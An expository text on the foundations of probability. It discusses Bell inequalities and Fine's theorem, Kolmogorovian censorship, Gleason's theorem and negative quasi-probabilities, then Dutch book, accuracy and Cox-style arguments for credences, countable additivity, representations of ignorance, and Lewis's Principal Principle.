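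No experiment can exclude superdeterminism, the hypothesis that the particles and whatever chooses the measurement settings are correlated from the start. Its defenders must hold that every random-number generator, however it works, happens to be correlated with the particles in just the way needed to produce the observed results.

### Fine's theorem

The measured results for any one pair of settings form an ordinary discrete measure with four outcomes. The conflict appears only when someone tries to combine all four pairs:

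- A agrees with B 85.4% of the time, and with B′ 85.4% of the time. So B and B′ can differ at most 29.3% of the time.
- A′ agrees with B 85.4% of the time and differs from B′ 85.4% of the time. So B and B′ must differ at least 70.7% of the time.

No frequency of "B and B′ differ" satisfies both conditions, so no joint frequencies fit the measurements. By contrast, many joint frequencies fitted the photographs in the earlier example, where the camera could photograph only one of two lamps at a time.

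In 1982 the philosopher Arthur Fine proved that the CHSH inequalities are the complete test for this kind of conflict. The minus sign in S can stand in front of any of the four products, and each version has an upper and a lower limit, which makes eight inequalities. A joint distribution of A, A′, B and B′ that reproduces the four observed pairs exists exactly when all eight hold (*Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem* (2014)). The table of sixteen combinations proves that they must hold if a joint distribution exists. The converse has a short proof when each single result is equally likely to be +1 or −1, as it is for the photons:

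1. Let x, y, z and w be the observed averages of AB, AB′, A′B and A′B′, and let c be a number still to be chosen for the average of BB′.
2. Give each combination of A, B and B′ the weight (1 + xAB + yAB′ + cBB′)/8. These weights add up to 1 and reproduce x, y and c. None is negative if c lies between |x + y| − 1 and 1 − |x − y|.
3. Do the same for A′, B and B′. Now c must also lie between |z + w| − 1 and 1 − |z − w|.
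4. Some c meets both conditions if |x + y| + |z − w| and |x − y| + |z + w| are both at most 2. Written out without the absolute values, these are the eight CHSH inequalities.
5. With such a c, draw B and B′ first. Then draw A and A′ independently of each other, each with its probabilities given B and B′. All four results now have a joint distribution.

For the photons, step 2 requires c to be at least 0.414 and step 3 requires it to be at most −0.414.

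By Fine's theorem, the experiments show that no event space contains all four results as events with the probabilities observed for each pair, if the settings neither influence distant results nor depend on the particles' values. The field of such a space would have to contain the event "A and A′ are both +1", and no probability for that event would satisfy the axioms and match the observed probabilities. Probabilities do add within each measurement, so the experiments don't show that additivity fails.

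### Giving the settings probabilities

László Szabó proposed a way to keep one event space, which he called "Kolmogorovian censorship". He illustrates it with a slightly magnetic coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 when a magnetic field is off and 0.2 when it is on. The probabilities of heads with the field off and tails with the field on add up to 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which breaks no law of probability because they apply under different conditions. If the field is on half the time, we can include its state in the outcomes. "On and heads" has weight 0.1, "on and tails" has 0.4, and the two outcomes with the field off have 0.25 each. The ratio formula then gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for heads given that the field is on.

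The same method works for the photons. Suppose each pair of settings has probability 1/4. An outcome is now a pair of settings together with a pair of results, so there are again sixteen outcomes, but they differ from the sixteen combinations above.

| Settings | Both +1 | Both −1 | Anna +1, Ben −1 | Anna −1, Ben +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| A and B′ | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
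| A′ and B | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| A′ and B′ | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

These weights are positive and add up to 1, apart from rounding, so they form a discrete measure. The quantum probabilities are its conditional probabilities given the settings. Grangier (2024) notes in *Kolmogorovian Censorship, Predictive Incompleteness, and the locality loophole in Bell experiments* that averaging each product over all the trials, counting it as 0 in trials with other settings, lowers S from 2.83 to 0.71. Bana and Durt proved in *Proof of Kolmogorovian Censorship* that such a measure exists for any finite number of quantum measurements, provided that the choices of measurement have an ordinary probability distribution and that incompatible measurements are never performed together.

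This refutes the claim that quantum data cannot fit Kolmogorov's axioms, but data that quantum theory forbids would fit them too. If we filled in the table for an imaginary device with S equal to 4, the weights would still form a discrete measure. Censorship therefore doesn't explain why the results of distant measurements match as they do. Grangier similarly complains that the origin of the matching remains as puzzling as before.

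The other drawback is that the settings need probabilities. In Delft, random-number generators supplied them. But an experimenter may choose a setting on a whim, and then the setting may have no probability, just as Joe's tossing his coin may have none. In *Questionable and Unquestionable in Quantum Mechanics*, Szabó, Gömöri and Gyenis (2023) use the relative frequencies with which experimenters choose each measurement, and they accept that these depend on the experimenter's will. They then assume that the frequencies of results given a measurement stay the same however often someone performs it, which experiments can check. These conditional frequencies describe the particles rather than the experimenter's choices.

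This separation is reasonable, but it brings back the original problem. The part that describes the particles is a list of conditional probabilities under different conditions, and Szabó and colleagues agree that such a list need not be a probability measure on one event space. One can also treat the settings as background conditions, as Easwaran suggested for Joe's coin, so that a free choice needs no probability. The philosopher Miklós Rédei has a related objection to censorship. He argues that if quantum probabilities appear only when someone measures, they are not features of quantum systems in themselves, which people who believe in objective chances may find hard to accept. Grangier accepts this and argues that a quantum state gives definite probabilities only once someone specifies the measurement.

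### Projections in place of sets

Quantum theory has a single formalism of its own for describing every measurement on a system. In a simple case, the system's state is an arrow of length 1 from the origin in three-dimensional space. An event is a line through the origin, a plane through it, the whole space, or the origin alone (the impossible event). An event's probability is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto it. This is the Born rule, and for a line at an angle θ to the arrow it gives cos²θ.

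Events represented by perpendicular lines exclude each other. A measurement with three possible results corresponds to three perpendicular lines. The arrow has length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of its shadows on the three lines add up to 1. Each measurement therefore has a discrete probability measure. Another measurement uses another set of perpendicular lines, and the same arrow gives the probabilities for both.

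The events do not form a field of sets. For two lines A and B, "A or B" is the plane that contains them both, and "A and B" is their intersection. A third line C in that plane shares only the origin with A and with B. So "C and (A or B)" is C, while "(C and A) or (C and B)" is the impossible event. For sets, the two expressions are always equal.

In Szabó's example, two lines lie in one plane with the arrow, about 18.4° from it on either side. Each line has probability 0.9, but their intersection has probability 0. In an ordinary event space, two events with probability 0.9 must both occur with probability at least 0.8. Szabó concludes that these numbers are not relative frequencies of events, and that quantum probability theory has no relevance to the real world. The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Each 0.9 correctly predicts the frequency of a result in trials where someone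 performs that measurement. But the intersection can't be read as "both results occur", because nobody can perform the two measurements together.

### Gleason's theorem and countable additivity

In 1957 Andrew Gleason proved that this geometry restricts the choice of probabilities much more than Kolmogorov's axioms do. Suppose each closed subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart) has a non-negative number, the whole space has the number 1, and the numbers add for every finite or infinite sequence of mutually perpendicular subspaces. If the space has at least three dimensions, the numbers must come from the Born rule, applied to one state or to a mixture of states.

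The theorem fails in a plane because each line is perpendicular to only one other. One can assign 1 to either line of each pair and 0 to the other without affecting any other pair. In three dimensions, each line belongs to infinitely many perpendicular triples, so a choice for one triple restricts the choices for other triples.

Gleason's theorem excludes every assignment that uses only the numbers 0 and 1. It therefore rules out the idea that a measurement reveals an existing value that does not depend on which other measurements accompany it, since every event would then already be true (1) or false (0). In 1967 Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker refuted this idea with a finite set of lines. A later version uses eighteen lines in four dimensions, which form nine sets of four mutually perpendicular lines, with each line in exactly two sets. Every set must contain exactly one line with value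 1, so counting set by set gives nine 1s. But this counts each such line twice, so the total must be even, and no such assignment exists.

Aubone and Iovino (2026), in *Finite Refutations in Countably Additive Quantum Probability*, ask what countable additivity contributes when the space has infinitely many dimensions. Suppose we assign probabilities only to the finite-dimensional subspaces, which get 0, and their perpendicular complements, which get 1. This assignment is finitely additive and is the quantum counterpart of the measure on finite and cofinite sets of whole numbers. For any finite list of these events, a state perpendicular to all the finite-dimensional subspaces involved gives the same probabilities by the Born rule. Countable additivity excludes the assignment, because an infinite sequence of perpendicular lines spans the space, and their probabilities would all be 0 but have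 to add up to 1.

Aubone and Iovino wrote axioms for countably additive quantum probability and added the hypothesis that every probability is 0 or 1. The combined theory is contradictory, but every finite selection of its axioms is consistent. They therefore refute it with a game between a challenger and a builder who claims to have a model:

1. The challenger invokes countable additivity along the endless list of perpendicular lines.
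2. The builder must name a finite beginning of the list whose lines have a total probability close to 1.
3. The builder's further answers single out one of these lines, with a probability close to 1.
4. The position of this line determines a four-dimensional subspace in which the argument with eighteen lines produces a contradiction.

Every play ends after finitely many steps, but no finite tree can cover all the plays, because the builder may go as far along the list as he likes before naming a line.

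If all closed subspaces count as events, countable additivity is not needed to rule out an assignment of 0s and 1s. Václav Alda showed in 1981 that repeating a finite contradiction in infinitely many separate blocks of dimensions rules out even a finitely additive assignment of this kind. Countable additivity matters in the smaller system of events, where no finite configuration of lines is enough to produce a contradiction.

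### Negative weights

One can also keep all sixteen combinations of A, A′, B and B′ and drop Axiom III. For the photons, each combination with S = 2 then has the weight (1 + √2)/16, about 0.151, and each with S = −2 has the weight (1 − √2)/16, about −0.026. The weights add up to 1, the average of S is 2√2, and their sums give the right positive probability for every pair of results that Anna and Ben can observe. But the event "S = 2" has probability of about 1.21. *Negative Probabilities, Fine's Theorem and Linear Positivity* (2012) uses Fine's theorem to show that a true probability distribution can replace such weights exactly when all eight CHSH inequalities hold.

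A negative weight is an aid to calculation and never has to match a frequency, because nobody can observe all four results on one trial. Similar weights make Feynman's remark about calculating probabilities more exact. Weiss (2026), in *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, follows Fuchs and Schack in comparing an experiment that someone performs with a reference measurement that nobody performs. For the simplest quantum system, the reference measurement can have four results, R₁ to R₄. If someone had performed it first, the theorem on total probability would give an event E a probability equal to the sum of P(E given Rᵢ) × P(Rᵢ) over the four results. Without it, the Born rule gives the same sum with 3P(Rᵢ) − 1/2 in place of each P(Rᵢ). If the four probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, the replacements are −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, which still add up to 1. This doesn't violate the theorem on total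 probability, which applies only when the reference measurement takes place. Kolmogorov's axioms alone imply no connection between the two experiments, and quantum theory adds this formula to connect them.

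## Degrees of belief and the chances that should guide them

Anna is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it will not. These numbers break the complement rule, but that alone gives her no reason to change them. Philosophers who think Anna is making a mistake have argued that her beliefs would cost her money, that they are needlessly far from the truth, or that they don't fit together as judgments must.

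### A Dutch book against Anna

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 used such bets to argue that credences should obey the axioms. The argument has three premises:

1. A person's credence in a proposition is the fair price, as a share of the stake, of a bet on it. "Fair" means that she would either buy or sell the bet at that price.
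2. Someone who accepts each of several bets accepts them all together.
3. Credences that allow a sure loss are irrational.

Anna considers €60 a fair price for a ticket that pays €100 if it rains, and also for one that pays €100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain | +€40 | −€60 |
| Ticket on no rain | −€60 | +€40 |
| Total | −€20 | −€20 |

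If she had given 0.4 to each, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for €80 and collected €100. Only prices that add up to €100 are safe. The same method enforces Axiom V in general. If Anna's prices for "one" and "two" on a die come to more than her price for "one or two", the bookmaker sells her the separate tickets and buys the combined one, and the payouts cancel. If they come to less, he does the reverse.

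If her degrees of belief obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at her fair prices can lose money in every case. By her own probabilities, each of these bets has an average gain of 0, so any finite set of them does too. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative average gain.

Anna could avoid the loss by refusing one of the tickets. Norton argues in *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of his book *The Material Theory of Induction*, that accepting bets is at most a way to measure belief, since a Buddhist with no material desires may still have beliefs. He also uses Hájek's example of a "Czech book", in which a benevolent bookmaker would buy both tickets from Anna for €120 and collect only €100. Anna would lose this sure profit if she corrected her beliefs.

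A better version of the argument treats the bets as a test of consistency. The two tickets together are worth exactly €100 in any weather, but Anna values them at €120, so she puts two prices on the same thing even if nobody offers her a bet. This version assumes that a package is worth the sum of its parts, which someone with non-additive credences would deny. Norton finds a similar assumption in the idea of a fair price. Over a long series of similar bets, buyers and sellers do equally well only if the price equals the share of bets that win, and such shares already obey the axioms.

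In 1991, Peter Walley proposed dropping the fair price. Anna might pay up to €30 for either ticket and sell either for no less than €70. No bookmaker can then guarantee her a loss, so she can avoid a sure loss without assigning a single number to each proposition.

### An accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument that doesn't involve money. It assumes that credences should be as close as possible to the truth, which has the value 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. One measure of the distance is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 so that weather forecasters could not improve their ratings by misreporting their opinions. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, so lower scores are better.

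| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

By switching to 0.5 and 0.5, Anna becomes more accurate whatever the weather. The same kind of improvement is possible for any pair of credences like hers that don't add up to 1. The two credences are the coordinates of a point in a square. The pairs that add up to 1 form a diagonal line, and its two ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are the two possible truths. The Brier score is the squared distance from the point to the end that turns out to be true. A point off the line gets closer to both ends if it moves to the nearest point on the line. For a point already on the line, the distances to the two ends add up to the length of the line. No point has a smaller total, so no other point is closer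 to both ends.

Norton replies in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, the next chapter of his book, that the argument depends entirely on squaring the gaps. If the score uses the plain gaps, Anna gets 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whatever the weather, and so does someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so she has no reason to change. Cubing the gaps can even favour credences that are not probabilities. With five possible outcomes, a person who gives each a credence of 0.2 scores 0.544 whichever outcome occurs. Someone who gives each 1/3 gets a lower, and so better, score of 0.444, although these credences add up to 5/3. With more than two outcomes, 2 is the only power that always favours probabilities.

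Joyce therefore has to justify his choice of score. In 1998 he listed six conditions, including a symmetry requirement that excludes every power except 2. In 2009 he conceded that not all of them were well justified, and relied on strictly proper scores, under which anyone whose credences are probabilities expects those credences to score better than any others. Many scores meet this condition. For example, a score can still use cubes for the outcomes that don't occur if the outcome that does occur adds 1/2 − 3x²/2 + x³ to the penalty, where x is the credence in it. With five outcomes, credences of 0.2 now score 0.480, and credences of 1/3 score 0.519.

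Norton objects that mathematicians designed these scores for people whose credences are already probabilities. If Anna weights the possible Brier scores by her own credences of 0.6 and 0.6, she does best to announce 0.5 and 0.5, which she doesn't believe. He therefore thinks it is circular to use such scores to show that credences must be probabilities. Joyce defends the scores by arguing that someone who knows a die is fair should have credence 1/6 in each face, so a reasonable score can't rank some other credences above these whatever face comes up. A score that adds up cubed errors does this. Norton answers that a neutral judge would be equally open to other kinds of credence.

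Norton's general complaint is that the premises of a valid proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion. This is true of every valid argument, and it is a weak objection when the premises are more obvious than the conclusion. Joyce's claim about the die is more obvious than the addition rule, but it assumes that the chances of a die add up.

### Cox's theorem and a 2026 reconstruction

The physicist Richard Cox asked what any numerical scale of plausibility would have to be like. In the version of 1961 he assumed:

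1. The plausibility of a proposition, given some evidence, is a real number.
2. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, given the same evidence.
3. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B.

The proof also assumes that the dependence is smooth and increases or decreases as expected, and that there are enough propositions to fill the scale. The plausibility of "A and B and D" must be the same whether we join A and B first or B and D first, so the rule in the third assumption must be multiplication, after a suitable change of scale. The second assumption then allows another change of scale that makes the plausibilities of A and "not A" add to 1. Cox's theorem is that any plausibilities that meet these conditions can be rescaled into probabilities.

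Cox's theorem shows only that degrees of belief meeting its conditions can be rescaled into probabilities, so Anna's numbers may satisfy those conditions. If 0.6 marks the halfway point on her personal scale, and her other numbers fit that scale, then raising each to the power 1.36 turns them into probabilities and her 0.6 into 0.5. The squared probabilities for a die, which were a problem for propensity theories, also meet Cox's conditions. The betting argument does fix the scale, because it uses prices.

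Norton objects that only people who already have probabilities in mind find Cox's assumptions natural. The physicist Edwin Jaynes defended the first assumption by saying that a reasoning robot would have to compute with real numbers, but computers handle many other structures. John Maynard Keynes thought that some degrees of support could not even be compared. The second assumption excludes people whose confidence in rain does not determine their confidence in "no rain", and some rival theories describe such people.

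Surace (2026), in *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, derives the addition rule without assuming real numbers. Each statement in a finite collection closed under "and", "or" and "not" gets a value that may be a complex number. Every collection is part of a larger one, and a statement keeps its value when someone considers only the smaller collection. Surace adds five principles:

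- In a limiting case, the values are those of ordinary true-or-false logic.
- The values of all the other statements determine the value of each statement.
- The rule for working it out depends only on the logical structure, whatever the labels.
- Every set of values that the other principles permit is allowed.
- When nothing distinguishes the basic statements, one value fixes all the others.

Any such values can be rescaled so that the values of mutually exclusive statements add. Some of the rescaled values are quasi-probabilities, which add up to 1 but may be negative, like the weights on the sixteen combinations in the quantum example. Probabilities are the quasi-probabilities that remain well behaved when someone considers only part of a collection. Surace's second principle is open to the same objection as Cox's second assumption. The values also describe statements rather than anyone's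 beliefs, so applying the result to Anna requires a further argument.

### Does the argument reach countable additivity?

Surace's principles yield only finite additivity, which the paper presents as a merit. The other arguments also use finitely many propositions, so they support Axioms III to V but leave Axiom VI open. In 1999 the philosopher Jon Williamson extended the Dutch book argument to infinitely many bets. Suppose Anna regards a lottery on the whole numbers as fair and gives each ticket credence 0. For each ticket, she then considers €0 a fair price for a promise to pay €1 if that ticket wins. If she gives away all these promises, she is certain to lose €1, because some ticket wins.

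De Finetti rejected this use of his own method. Howson (2008), in *De Finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, traces the refusal to de Finetti's view of consistency rules. De Finetti often described these rules as logical, and he didn't think logic could forbid someone to treat all the numbers alike.

Anna can also answer Williamson by accepting that finite packages of fair bets are fair and denying it for infinite ones. Any finite number of her promises is harmless, since she is certain that none of those tickets will win, but all of them together amount to a promise to pay €1, which she would never give away. *Countable additivity and the de Finetti lottery* (2004) instead generalizes the betting set-up slightly, which allows the lottery and keeps the argument for the axiom in other cases. For example, a person who is willing to swap a bet on one ticket for a bet on another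 shows that she finds them equally likely, even if neither bet has a price of its own.

The accuracy argument doesn't help Williamson. If we score only Anna's credences about single tickets, her zeros get a Brier score of 1 whichever ticket wins. If she switched to credences p₁, p₂, p₃, …, her score when ticket k wins would be 1 − 2pₖ plus the sum of the squares of all her credences. For this to be below 1 whichever ticket wins, every pₖ would have to exceed half that sum. But infinitely many credences that add up to 1 can't all exceed a fixed positive number.

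Learning raises a more serious problem. In an earlier example, a coin toss chose between a fair lottery and a biased one, and whichever ticket won, the observer became convinced that the lottery was biased. Howson argued in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) that the problem comes from conditionalization, the rule that someone who learns E should replace each credence with the earlier credence given E. He concluded that conditionalization can't be a general rule without countable additivity. In the posthumous *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), he favoured a rule that is weaker than countable additivity but still excludes the fair lottery, and he left open whether to adopt countable additivity itself.

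Evidence can also fail to change such a person's credences. Suppose Anna listens every day for a bell that may never ring. She gives credence 1/2 to "never" and spreads the other half evenly over all future days, so each day has credence 0. After a thousand silent days, her credence in "never" is still 1/2, because she was certain, on either hypothesis, that the first thousand days would be silent. The same holds for any number of days, so if the bell never rings, she gets no closer to the truth. With countable additivity, her credence that the bell will first ring after day n would shrink to 0 as n grows, so her credence in "never" would rise towards 1 as silent days passed.

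Paul Lévy proved a general theorem of this kind. If a person's probabilities are countably additive, they give probability 1 to the event that her credence in a hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, provided that the whole endless series of observations would settle the matter. In 2021 Nielsen claimed to have found exactly how much of the axiom a stronger kind of convergence needs. This kind requires credences to approach the truth at a common pace, apart from exceptions whose total probability can be as small as one likes. Nielsen's conditions were:

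- For every event, some event that finitely many observations decide differs from it with as small a probability as one likes.
- Countable additivity holds for the time at which a credence first rises above any given level.

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, proved that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They constructed a finitely additive probability that meets both conditions and whose credences converge to the truth with probability 1, but not almost uniformly. For any margin of error, the credences come within that margin by a common time outside a small set of exceptions, but no single small set works for every margin. Nielsen's proof chose the exceptions only after fixing the margin. Countable additivity would allow the exceptions for all margins to be combined into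 one small set, but finite additivity does not limit the combined set's probability.

Khan and colleagues also proved that some probabilities that are not countably additive achieve the stronger convergence. A person who wants to learn the truth in the long run therefore has a reason to avoid Anna's beliefs about the bell, but no reason to accept Axiom VI in full.

### Ignorance

Ben knows nothing about a certain coin, not even whether it has two different sides. If he gives heads credence 1/2 because he has no reason to favour either result, his credence is the same as that of someone who knows the coin is fair. Critics conclude that one number can't represent both ignorance and knowledge.

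The usual reply is that Ben's other credences differ from those of someone who knows the coin is fair. If Ben treats every bias of the coin as equally likely, his credence in two heads in a row is 1/3, while the other person's is 1/4. After seeing one head, Ben raises his credence in another to 2/3, while the other person's stays at 1/2. This is a good answer if Ben has a reason to treat the biases as equally likely, but which credences he gets by treating possibilities equally depends on how he describes them.

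Bas van Fraassen's cube factory shows the difficulty. The factory makes cubes with edges of up to 1 metre, and Ben knows nothing else about it. How confident should he be that the next cube has an edge of at most half a metre? If he spreads his credence evenly over the possible lengths, the answer is 1/2. The same cubes have faces of at most a quarter of a square metre, so if he spreads it evenly over the possible areas, the answer is 1/4. Spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8. All three answers are consistent with the axioms, so Ben can't use them to choose between length, area and volume.

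Norton keeps the even-handedness but gives up the requirement that degrees of support be probabilities. For a state of complete ignorance, he assigns the same degree of support to every proposition that is neither certain nor impossible. Ben then has no more support for "at most half a metre" than for "at most a tenth of a metre", although the first must be true whenever the second is. Norton recommends this only for the rare cases in which the evidence gives no guidance.

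Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, resemble discrete probability measures, but the weights go on sets of outcomes as well as on single ones. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. Belief in A is the total weight on subsets of A. The plausibility of A is the total weight on sets that share at least one outcome with A.

| Evidence about a toss | Weights | Belief in heads | Belief in tails | Plausibility of heads |
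|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 1/2 on {H}, 1/2 on {T} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| None | 1 on {H, T} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A witness who is reliable 80% of the time, and otherwise guesses, reports heads | 0.8 on {H}, 0.2 on {H, T} | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Ignorance about a coin and knowledge that it is fair now have different belief values. But Axiom V fails, because in the second row the beliefs in heads and tails add up to 0 while belief in "heads or tails" is 1. Cox's second assumption fails too, since belief in tails is 0 in the last two rows but belief in heads differs. Norton points out that someone with no evidence gives belief 0 to both heads and a contradiction. Only their plausibilities differ, with 1 for heads and 0 for the contradiction.

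If Ben's credences are imprecise, he has a set of probability measures instead of a single one, as in the earlier example of Joe's coin. Each measure satisfies the axioms, and the lowest and highest probabilities they give an event correspond to Walley's buying and selling prices. For the cube, his credence could range from 1/8 to 1/2, or from 0 to 1 if he includes every measure.

But if Ben includes every measure, he can never learn from experience. Even after 100 heads, his set still contains measures on which the next toss is certain to land tails, so his credence in heads still runs from 0 to 1. A smaller set would let him learn, but he has no information to help him choose one. Imprecision can also cost him money. If someone offers him a ticket on heads for €40 and then a ticket on tails for €40, each paying €100 if it wins, he may refuse both when he considers each offer alone, although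 buying both would earn him €20 for certain.

### Lewis's Principal Principle

Ben's problem disappears if he learns the coin's chance of landing heads. In his 1980 paper, Lewis expressed the link between known chances and credences as follows. Let C be any reasonable initial credence function, meaning credences that would lead to reasonable beliefs after any course of experience. Let X be the proposition that A has chance x at time t, where x is some number from 0 to 1. Let E be any proposition that is compatible with X and admissible at t. Then

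C(A given X and E) = x

Lewis called this the Principal Principle. Evidence is admissible if it bears on A only by telling us about A's chance. Lewis gave no exact definition, but he counted as admissible both the history of the world up to t and hypotheses about how chances depend on history. The principle would be empty if no evidence were admissible and would contradict itself if all evidence were.

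Suppose Anna is certain that a coin to be tossed at noon has a 50% chance of landing heads. She then learns that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. If she remains certain of the chance, her credence in heads should stay at 50%, though she might do better to doubt that the chance is 50%. But if a reliable witness tells her that the noon toss landed heads, that report is inadmissible evidence, and her credence should rise close to 100%.

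Someone who is unsure of an event's chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. In one of Lewis's examples, a person has credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

### Why chances obey the axioms

Lewis used the principle to derive laws of chance from laws of credence:

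1. Let H be the complete history of the world up to time t, and T the complete theory of how chances depend on history. Both are admissible.
2. H and T together imply the chance at t of every proposition that has one. Adding X to them therefore adds nothing, and the principle becomes: the chance of A at t is C(A given H and T).
3. C obeys the axioms, and for a fixed condition the ratio formula always turns one probability measure into another.
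4. So chances are never negative, a certain event has chance 1, and the chances of two events that exclude each other add.

This answers the question that propensity theorists left open about the die with squared numbers. Anyone who thought those numbers were the chances and followed the Principal Principle would have credences that break the addition rule and that a bookmaker could exploit. So either the numbers are not the chances or the principle is wrong.

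The derivation doesn't yield every axiom. Lewis assumed that the propositions with chances form a field. He also assumed only that credences are finitely additive, so showing that chances obey Axiom VI requires a separate argument that credences must obey it too. Step 3 requires the credence in the conjunction of H and T to be above zero. There are so many possible histories that Lewis had to allow infinitesimal credences to guarantee this.

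Lewis derives additive chances from additive credences, so the case for additive credences can't depend on additive chances without circularity. The Dutch book argument doesn't depend on them, but Joyce's defence of his scores does. He argues that a score shouldn't rule out credences of 1/6 in each face of a die, because they match the chances if the die is fair. If non-additive chances were possible, the same reasoning would apply to the non-additive credences that match them, so he must assume that chances are additive.

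*Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* notes that Lewis later abandoned the principle for a variant because he had come to think that chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones. On that view, a theory T can give a positive chance to a future that would make T false, but credence in that future given T must be 0. The variant sets credence given H and T equal to chance given T. Under the variant, step 4 holds for chances conditional on T, and for the chances themselves only when conditioning on T does not change them.

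### Humphreys' objection

Humphreys complained that the "co-production" reading makes propensities obey the probability calculus "at the expense of losing the characteristic dispositional content of conditional propensities". Lewis also defines conditional chance as a ratio of chances, so he gets the same backward value of 1 for the photon. That value doesn't measure any influence of the later event on the earlier one.

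Humphreys' paradox doesn't undermine the derivation, because steps 1 to 4 concern unconditional chances at a single time. But his remark applies to the derivation as a whole. Lewis shows that anything that guides reasonable credence as chances do must obey the axioms. He doesn't show that physical tendencies are additive, and his argument would be the same if chances had nothing to do with causes.

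Lewis recovers some of the causal side by describing how chances change. A later chance is the earlier chance given everything that has happened in between. At emission the photon has a 0.4 chance of passing through the mirror. If it reaches the mirror, this rises to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is the forward propensity that Humphreys started from. The chance at emission is the weighted average of the possible later chances, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, a rule that Suárez had to assume for his indexed chances.

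Once the photon has passed through, the chance that it reached the mirror is 1 because the arrival lies in the past. Lewis gets this difference between past and future from admissibility, since information about the past is generally admissible and similar information about the future is not. He didn't try to say what feature of the world justifies the difference. The direction of causes therefore enters through the bridge principle, not the axioms. A propensity theorist can add that a set-up's causal tendency makes a credence of 0.5 reasonable, but would then have to explain why a tendency of strength 0.5 deserves exactly that credence, which Lewis's principle takes for granted.
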